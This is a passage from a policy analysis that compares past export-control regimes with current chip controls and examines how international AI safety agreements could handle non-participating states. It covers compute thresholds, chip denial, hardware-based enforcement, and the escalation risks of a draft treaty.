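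China argued in effect that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered the new sales. Its foreign ministry pointed to a 2003 agreement, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. Patil, an Indian analyst, traces the cooperation to an open-ended 1986 agreement. Neither argument fits well with the assurance members remembered from 2004, because listing remaining obligations implies that the list is complete.

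The other 45 members did not agree on a response. Several asked for clarification at the group's 2010 meeting, and Chinese officials replied vaguely that all exports would follow the guidelines. Members could object but could not stop the sale. Washington was badly placed to lead a protest because in 2008 it had persuaded the group to exempt India, which, like Pakistan, has nuclear weapons and does not open all its facilities to inspection. China had gone along with that exemption while invoking "non-discrimination", according to the Carnegie article. Washington was also holding a security dialogue with Pakistan and had reason to keep its criticism quiet.

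The International Atomic Energy Agency approved inspections of the two new reactors, so they were still under some oversight after the sale. But China later built more reactors at Karachi. In 2016 the Arms Control Association, an American research group, gave China a failing grade for nuclear export controls, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

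The NSG survived, and its rule still covers most of the world, but the rule no longer restrains a major power that wants to supply a close partner. Other sellers did not rush to supply Pakistan. As in the numerical example, a supplier with little prospect of Pakistani orders probably lost almost nothing by refusing them, so China's sales gave it no reason to start selling. The NSG's survival is weak evidence that a chip regime could survive a similar breach, because Chinese fabs are among the toolmakers' largest customers.

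### Wassenaar since 2022

Russia has stayed in the Wassenaar Arrangement since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and has kept blocking proposals. It has also kept Montenegro from joining. The other members can't readily remove Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and Russia would vote against its own removal (WorldECR, 2024).

Despite the deadlock, the control regimes, including Wassenaar, made incremental updates to their lists in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Members have also used the meetings to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing, and then adopted those controls outside the arrangement.

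By September 2024, eleven individual states (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) had introduced or announced controls similar to new American ones, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Together these controls covered 24 technologies, though not every country controlled all of them. In September 2025 the European Commission put on the EU's common list many of the items Russia had blocked, including chipmaking and testing equipment and advanced computing circuits (WorldECR, *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements*, 2025). In December, Britain introduced broadly matching rules.

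The EU step mattered because the common list binds all 27 member states, including those that had never adopted national controls. The step may explain why the Netherlands revoked its separate order on dual-use goods that November.

Wassenaar has therefore survived mostly in name, while a smaller group has taken over the work of agreeing on lists. The existing lists are still useful. Western states based their 2022 restrictions on exports to Russia partly on the lists of regimes to which Russia belonged (SIPRI). But the substitute arrangements use Wassenaar's methods and share its main weakness, which is that each government still decides alone which licences to grant.

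### How today's chip controls compare

| | Pipeline, 1982 | COCOM, 1987 | NSG and Pakistan | Wassenaar since 2022 | Chip controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Agreed on Soviet arms, not on gas | Strong | Weak | Strong among the states acting outside it | Partial |
| Hold-out's position | European firms held the station contracts | Evaders in several countries | Pakistan's reactor supplier | A veto, not a large market share | ASML dominates lithography |
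| Substitutes for the target | French rotors, then Soviet turbines | Few outside the West | Few | Varies by item | Nikon for DUV, none for EUV |
| Penalties | American, soon dropped | Mainly from the firms' own governments | None | None | American, with more proposed |
| Leading state's conduct | Kept selling grain | Left punishment mostly to allies | Won an exemption for India | Rewarded matching controls | Licensed H200 sales to China |
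| Survived in name | COCOM did | Until 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survived in effect | Pipeline ban did not | Partly | Not for Pakistan | Through national and EU lists | Partly |

The dispute over the MATCH Act most resembles the pipeline dispute. In both, Washington claimed authority over European machines because of their American technology, put existing business at risk and kept a profitable trade of its own with the target. In 1982, European firms were ready to obey American law until their governments told them not to, which is a reason to take the EU's talk of a common response seriously.

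The main difference is that China has no comparable replacement for ASML's machines. The Soviet Union had older pipelines and was beginning to produce larger turbines of its own, so the CIA predicted a delay of only about a year. A ban on ASML's machines that held for several years would therefore do more damage than the pipeline ban could have, and the allies would find it harder to argue that their sacrifice was pointless.

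The Toshiba case is a limited guide to the Dutch one. Toshiba broke a rule that its own government accepted and had strong reasons to enforce, whereas ASML's sales of older DUV machines break no Dutch rule. The deception alleged in the Supermicro case is a closer modern parallel to Toshiba. In such cases, the experience of 1987 suggests letting the home government impose the penalty, as long as it answers requests for evidence from abroad.

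The chip controls share a problem with the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which is that the leading state has made an exception. China's nuclear sales to Pakistan began long before the exemption for India, so the exemption did not cause them, but it made them harder to condemn. American licences for H200 chips have had a similar effect on Dutch opinion. Washington could partly repair this by applying the test it wants for Dutch machines to its own chip sales.

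The chip controls also lack the shared threat that held COCOM together. During the Cold War the allies faced the Soviet army in Europe and sold the Soviet bloc relatively little. The Dutch government accepts that advanced chips can strengthen the Chinese military, but sales to China made up 29 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025. In terms of the numerical example, COCOM's members valued restraint more than today's chip exporters do and lost less revenue from it.

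### Small strict groups and large weak ones

Some experts conclude from Wassenaar's deadlock that a small group with strict rules would do better than a large one with weak rules. The arithmetic depends on how much of the supply the small group controls:

share denied = group's share of supply × share of sales it refuses

Suppose a large group controls all the supply but refuses only 40 per cent of sales to the target, so it denies the target 40 per cent of the supply. A small group that controls 95 per cent of the supply and refuses 90 per cent of sales denies about 86 per cent. If the small group controls only 40 per cent of the supply, the same policy denies 36 per cent, which is less than the large group denies. At that refusal rate, the small group must control more than 44 per cent of the supply to deny more than the large group, and it needs a larger share if outsiders can expand production.

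The historical record only partly supports the claim. COCOM, with 16 members and a strict procedure for exceptions, probably restrained sales more than Wassenaar, which has 42 members and no such procedure. But COCOM's members also had a common enemy, so its rules may have been strict because the members already agreed. The pipeline ban was a strict rule applied to much the same small group, and it collapsed within five months because the allies had never accepted it. The NSG had 46 members and a strict written rule, which failed to restrain one of the most powerful of them. Strict rules last when members consent to them, and consent is easier to get in a small group but not guaranteed.

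The states acting outside Wassenaar adopted controls that Russia would have blocked indefinitely, so a smaller group can act faster. They have not yet shown that it can also be stricter, because they do not make licensing decisions jointly.

Conditions are good for a lithography control regime because the Netherlands, Japan and the United States control nearly all the machines and many of the essential parts. These three governments could enforce most of the controls themselves. They would gain more from a COCOM-style rule requiring each other's consent for sales to advanced Chinese fabs than from admitting another twenty members. The Dutch would give up some discretion but gain a vote on American exports, which the MATCH Act does not offer them.

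Controls on finished chips need a wider group of participating countries, because traders can divert chips through almost any country. COCOM had the same difficulty. The National Academies panel called COCOM's checks on exports to third countries the weakest link in the system, since few members inspected buyers there or kept lists of known diverters. The panel also thought COCOM's control list was too long to enforce and that its length encouraged laxness.

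The panel proposed that cooperating countries apply common controls on exports to countries outside the group and trade more freely among themselves. It recognised that a country might stay outside as an unrestricted trading hub, and proposed that the group strictly control exports to that country. This threat could work against a hub that imports every chip it handles, but it would work much less well against the Netherlands, whose machines the rest of the group cannot replace.

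## Designing AI safety agreements for non-participating states

Non-participating states are a bigger problem for AI safety agreements, in which states agree to limit or monitor dangerous AI development, than for export controls. An export control that denies a rival 99 per cent of the chips it wants will keep that rival far behind, but a safety agreement that covers 99 per cent of the world's chips can still fail because of the other 1 per cent. The world has at least 15 million H100-equivalents, so 1 per cent is at least 150,000, enough for a single developer anywhere to train a very large model within weeks.

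### How few chips can break a limit

Most proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a threshold a hundred times higher, 10^26, as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny.

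The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^17 and reach a total of 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips, a developer reaches 10^26 in the same time. The last column of the table gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a data centre of each size.

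| H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Ease of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | Probably difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

A cluster of about 1,000 H100s is hard to police because it can exceed the lower limit in a month, intelligence agencies may not notice it, and its chips would have cost only about $31 million in 2025. The new American rule on remote access applies to data centres with at least about 750 H100s, and one just below that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days.

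Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s. They calculate that 16 chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, assuming fast, low-precision arithmetic. With slower, more precise arithmetic, the estimate would be five years.

Developers also need less compute as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, matching today's 10^26-operation training run would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations (10^26 ÷ 3^4), which 1,000 H100s could perform in about five weeks. Belfield argues that states cannot easily stockpile chips, because newer generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is reassuring if the aim is to keep a lead, but much less so if it is to enforce a fixed limit, because an old chip can train a more capable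 model each year even as it falls further behind the newest ones. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on training methods, but outsiders could continue theirs.

The number of training operations is only a rough proxy for danger. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so a run above 10^24 operations would not necessarily do harm. An agreement with gaps can also buy time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

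### Denying chips to outsiders

Belfield's proposal copies nuclear governance, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. For AI, a new international agency would check whether each state regulates its developers properly. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standard could buy again.

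The scheme targets "compute havens", countries that would use lax rules to attract AI developers, as tax havens use low taxes to attract companies. Belfield expects chip-producing states to join because they will regulate their own developers and will not want a haven to undercut them. Only a handful of governments would have to act, and a basic chip registry could start with reports from six companies.

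Belfield would begin with the registry, add audits and then security features on the chips, and deny chips to non-participants only in the fourth phase. The whole process could take years or decades. A government that planned to stay outside the agreement could buy chips throughout the first three phases, as Chinese fabs bought lithography machines before the Dutch controls took effect. Members could reduce this risk by making inspection a condition of large sales from the start.

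In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) similarly proposes denying chips to outsiders, but offers them more for joining. Members would make three commitments: to regulate their most advanced AI, to share its benefits, and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. Poorer members might receive cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.

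Generous benefits are risky because a state could collect chips or models and then leave the agreement. O'Keefe wants benefits that help the recipient but are of little use to a defector. Access to a model that runs in another member's data centre meets this aim better than a shipment of chips, because the supplier can cut off access. But a government that fears losing access will value it less.

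Both schemes depend on non-members needing products made in member states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding pressure through trade. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies, somewhat as international bodies set standards for aviation and shipping. Members would not export specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions or import goods whose supply chains include AI from those jurisdictions. A non-member with its own chip industry could ignore the export ban but would still lose customers in member states.

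The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified AI system helped to design a car or write its software. Members could more easily bar AI services that companies sell openly under their own names. The proposal also excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, a large gap that Trager, Kreps and Harack acknowledge in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. A certified state could therefore run its most dangerous project in a defence ministry.

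### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The institute argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of an executive council. Every party would declare its chip clusters and accept inspectors.

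The draft denies non-parties more than the other proposals do. Article I would let only parties own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, parties would by default refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They would also need authorisation to sell non-parties other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including many used in cars and household electronics. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though the draft's commentary suggests that parties could stop this too.

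Chipmaking equipment would face strict rules even between parties, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Each sale would need the agreement of the whole executive council, so the United States could block ASML's sales to China, as it wants to do now, but China could also block ASML's sales to Intel. The Dutch government would have no vote unless it joined the council.

Article XV allows a party to withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing party would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This closes a gap in the nuclear regime, which North Korea left to continue its weapons programme. But a government that intends to break the limit is unlikely to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make withdrawal harder, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently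 disable each other's clusters, or chips that need regular approval from several states to keep working.

The parties would monitor outsiders mainly through their own intelligence services. Article X encourages this but does not require it. If an outsider appeared to be trying to build superintelligence, the parties would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions" under Article XII, including cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. A party that withdrew would remain exposed to these measures.

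States that cannot easily sign the agreement could still accept inspections. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. Taiwan's participation matters more than that of most other states because, without inspectors there, the coalition could not count new chips as they leave the factory.

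### Agreements that rely on the chips themselves

Secure processors attached to AI chips, known as FlexHEGs, could support a different kind of agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe two versions in *Part III* of a series on these devices. In the first, the processors only provide evidence of how each side has used its chips, and each side complies because the other would otherwise stop complying. In the second, the chips cannot run forbidden work, and nobody can change the chips' rules without approval from the main members.

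Aarne and Petrie test whether two rival blocs would keep such a bargain. They give continued cooperation a value of 1. A bloc that secretly defects starts a race, which it may win. It will stay in the agreement if:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both blocs. The left side of the inequality is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the chance of winning, so defection is worthwhile only for a bloc with at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection should keep the chance below that, because the other bloc could respond before the defector built a large lead. The threshold is sensitive to the value of winning, and falls to 56 per cent if winning is worth 2.

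The model does not include non-participating states, and a threat to stop complying does not deter a state that never complied. Such a state can also change the members' calculations. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe while both members hold back. If the danger would be the same during a race, it lowers the value of cooperating and of defecting in equal proportion, and the threshold stays at 74 per cent. But if a member thinks it could remove the danger by winning the race, only cooperation loses value, and the threshold falls to 0.9 ÷ 1.35, or 67 per cent, which makes the agreement harder to sustain.

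Suppliers could sell chips with built-in rules to non-participating states instead of refusing every sale. A chip that blocks forbidden training runs enforces the limit whether or not its owner's government has signed the agreement, even if the chip is smuggled. Belfield suggests a simpler version, in which countries that would not receive ordinary chips could get chips with restricted networking, which are of little use for large training runs. The main weaknesses are that a flaw in the device could disable the restrictions on many chips at once, and that the millions of chips already sold would remain unrestricted.

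### Whether outsiders still need members' chips

All of these schemes become much less effective if a non-participating state can get enough chips elsewhere. In 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". O'Keefe was more cautious, warning that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined.

China could break either safety limit, 10^24 or 10^26 operations, without new foreign chips, even if it is not fully self-sufficient. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. If each had only a tenth of an H100's computing power, a deliberately low figure, together they would equal 57,200 H100s. A developer with all of them could reach the lower limit in 12 hours and the higher one in 51 days. Connecting so many weaker chips would waste some of their computing power, but they could lose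 most of it and still break the lower limit within days.

China still needs foreign machines, parts and engineers to increase chip production quickly. Controls on chipmaking equipment could limit how many large projects it can run at once and how fast it replaces old chips. These controls help preserve a lead and might give the Chinese government a reason to negotiate, but they could not stop a training run on chips that China already has.

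Most other countries have no comparable chip industry and would have to import. They could buy from China if it also stayed outside the agreement. At a tenth of an H100 each, 10,000 Huawei chips would match the 1,000-chip cluster described above and make up less than 2 per cent of Huawei's shipments in that half-year. Chinese buyers want those chips too, so China would have to decide that supplying the other country was worth having fewer chips for domestic buyers.

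A small project could also use smuggled or rented chips. A thousand H100s would be less than 0.2 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on governments being able to check how buyers use chips, detect diversion and stop restricted users from renting computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. Chip denial is therefore a fairly good way to stop a project that needs 100,000 advanced chips in a country without a chip industry, but it works poorly if the project needs only 1,000.

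### When the hold-out is a major power or a data centre host

If the United States stayed outside, Belfield's and O'Keefe's schemes would lose the state that is supposed to lead them. The other supplier countries could still stop American projects from growing. TSMC could stop making chips for them, South Korean companies could withhold memory chips, and ASML could withhold lithography machines. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, and the supplier countries depend on the United States for their defence.

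Trager and colleagues' import rules might put more pressure on Washington, because American AI companies want foreign customers. Belfield mentions another source of leverage in a separate proposal for a joint Western AI project. If Washington tried to go ahead alone, allies could pool their chip supply, researchers and cheap energy in their own project. That would slow the American effort but also add a second frontier project, contrary to the purpose of a safety agreement.

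China makes its own chips, so it would be just as hard to force into an agreement. Belfield thinks an international AI agency would more likely begin with American allies alone. Such a group could agree on safety standards, but it could not guarantee that other countries would follow them. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement avoids this weakness by requiring both the United States and China to join from the start, but it also gives each a veto. The council needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection or formally find a violation, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision. If either country accused the other of cheating, it would have to rely on its own intelligence and sanctions.

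Countries that host large data centres have less bargaining power than either, but more than their lack of chip factories suggests. Washington has authorised 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 83 days. The supplier could refuse the next delivery, but by then the host would have enough chips to break either limit.

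Besides delivering chips in small batches, members could make inspections a condition of sale. Belfield also describes chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed approval from outside. Many hosts would refuse to give a foreign government that much power over their economy, but they might accept it if several states, including the host, shared control of the approvals.

### Free riding and the lost lead

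In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that binding agreements would restrain the United States while its rivals caught up or overtook it. In their view, authoritarian governments would never consider themselves bound, and states in general cheat when their security is at stake. They add that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant.

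The strictest proposal, from Scher and colleagues, would require developers to give inspectors all their training code and supervised access to all their training data for any run above 10^22 operations. A less intrusive agreement could rely on counting chips and restricting the connections between them, but it would provide weaker evidence of compliance.

Authoritarian states have sometimes accepted binding limits, contrary to the claim that they never do. In a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to continuous foreign monitoring outside a plant that had made intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors also carried out hundreds of site visits in the first years of the START nuclear treaty. Both treaties gave Washington and Moscow the same rights and duties. McBride and Thierer have a better case against agreements without China, because a rival outside the agreement would have accepted no obligations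 in return for the members' restraint.

How much of their lead members would lose depends on whether they halt frontier development or only regulate it. Belfield's and O'Keefe's schemes would regulate it while denying chips to outsiders, so members could stay ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that their halt would give up the American lead. They consider this worthwhile because they think a race could end in human extinction, so a reader who puts that risk close to zero has little reason to accept that loss.

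A suspension clause could reassure members who fear free riding. If inspectors or intelligence agencies found that an outsider had exceeded the limit, members could raise the limit together under common safety rules, so they would not have to choose between falling behind and leaving the agreement. However, an outsider could end the limit for everyone by breaking it, and a member that wanted to resume racing might exaggerate the evidence.

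### The pacing proposals of 2026

The leaders of two American AI companies proposed slower development in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require laboratories to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

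Neither an American law nor an agreement between laboratories would by itself bind a foreign developer that chose not to take part. An agreement binds only the laboratories that sign it. An American law can reach foreign companies through their American chips and customers, but it has little power over a Chinese laboratory using Huawei's chips.

A short delay is easier to defend against the free-riding objection than a decades-long halt. If the American lead is still about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of it. Several waits could use up all of it unless Chinese laboratories also waited or the chip controls slowed them. OpenAI's evolving limits would be more flexible, because laboratories could raise them if an outsider came close. The limits would then depend on the outsider's progress as well as the quality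 of the safeguards.

### Legitimacy

Belfield acknowledges that the Secure Chips Agreement could draw the same complaint as the NPT, that it allows only some states to have a dangerous technology. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips and had no effective regime for regulating frontier AI when Belfield wrote, might resent the restrictions. The complaint is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons because the chips also support medicine, business and education.

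Dependence on American decisions is already a practical problem for other countries. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes what happened when Washington required licences for foreign access to certain frontier models. The developer could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The interruption was short, but it gave the affected governments good reason to want chips and models that Washington cannot turn off.

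Belfield answers one version of the complaint by arguing that China would gain from the agreement, because it would offer a way to regain the access to advanced chips that existing controls cut off. That argument has weakened since January 2026, when Washington began to consider licences for H200 sales to China without asking the Chinese government to accept any limit on AI development.

O'Keefe's answer is more convincing because the countries due to receive benefits would help write the benefit-sharing terms, and common procedures would restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one vote on changes to the rules built into chips. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement does less to address the complaint. Its council could amend the whole text without a vote by the other parties, and would at first consist of the two countries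 with the most to gain from keeping others behind.

### Escalation

The threat of force is the most dangerous part of that draft. Scher and colleagues argue that states would probably act against a rogue superintelligence project whatever the treaty said, and that written rules would make such action more predictable. Article XII requires each action to be necessary and proportionate. The acting state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a government.

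Those safeguards bind only the parties. Parties promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but a non-party that is attacked has made no such promise. The draft also bases the right to act on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A state that had only trained a model could plausibly say it had attacked nobody.

Mistakes are also likely. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can pass the main limit in a month, so a university or company could trigger the presumption without that aim. A party may act on what it considers credible evidence, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. American officials spent years on the Megaspeed case without publicly establishing where 50,000 chips had gone, and evidence that incomplete would be a poor basis for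 a military strike.

A higher threshold for military action than for inspections would reduce this danger. Parties could respond to a suspected 10^24 run with questions and trade restrictions, and consider force only for a far larger project that several governments had independently confirmed. They would accept a greater risk of missing a small but dangerous project in return for a lower risk of starting a war over a harmless one.

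The threat to bomb data centres would also be least credible against the outsiders that matter most. A coalition might bomb one in a small country, but it would be very unlikely to do so in China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons. If either country stayed out, the coalition would have to rely on trade measures, slowing its supply of new chips, and offering it terms it preferred to an AI race.
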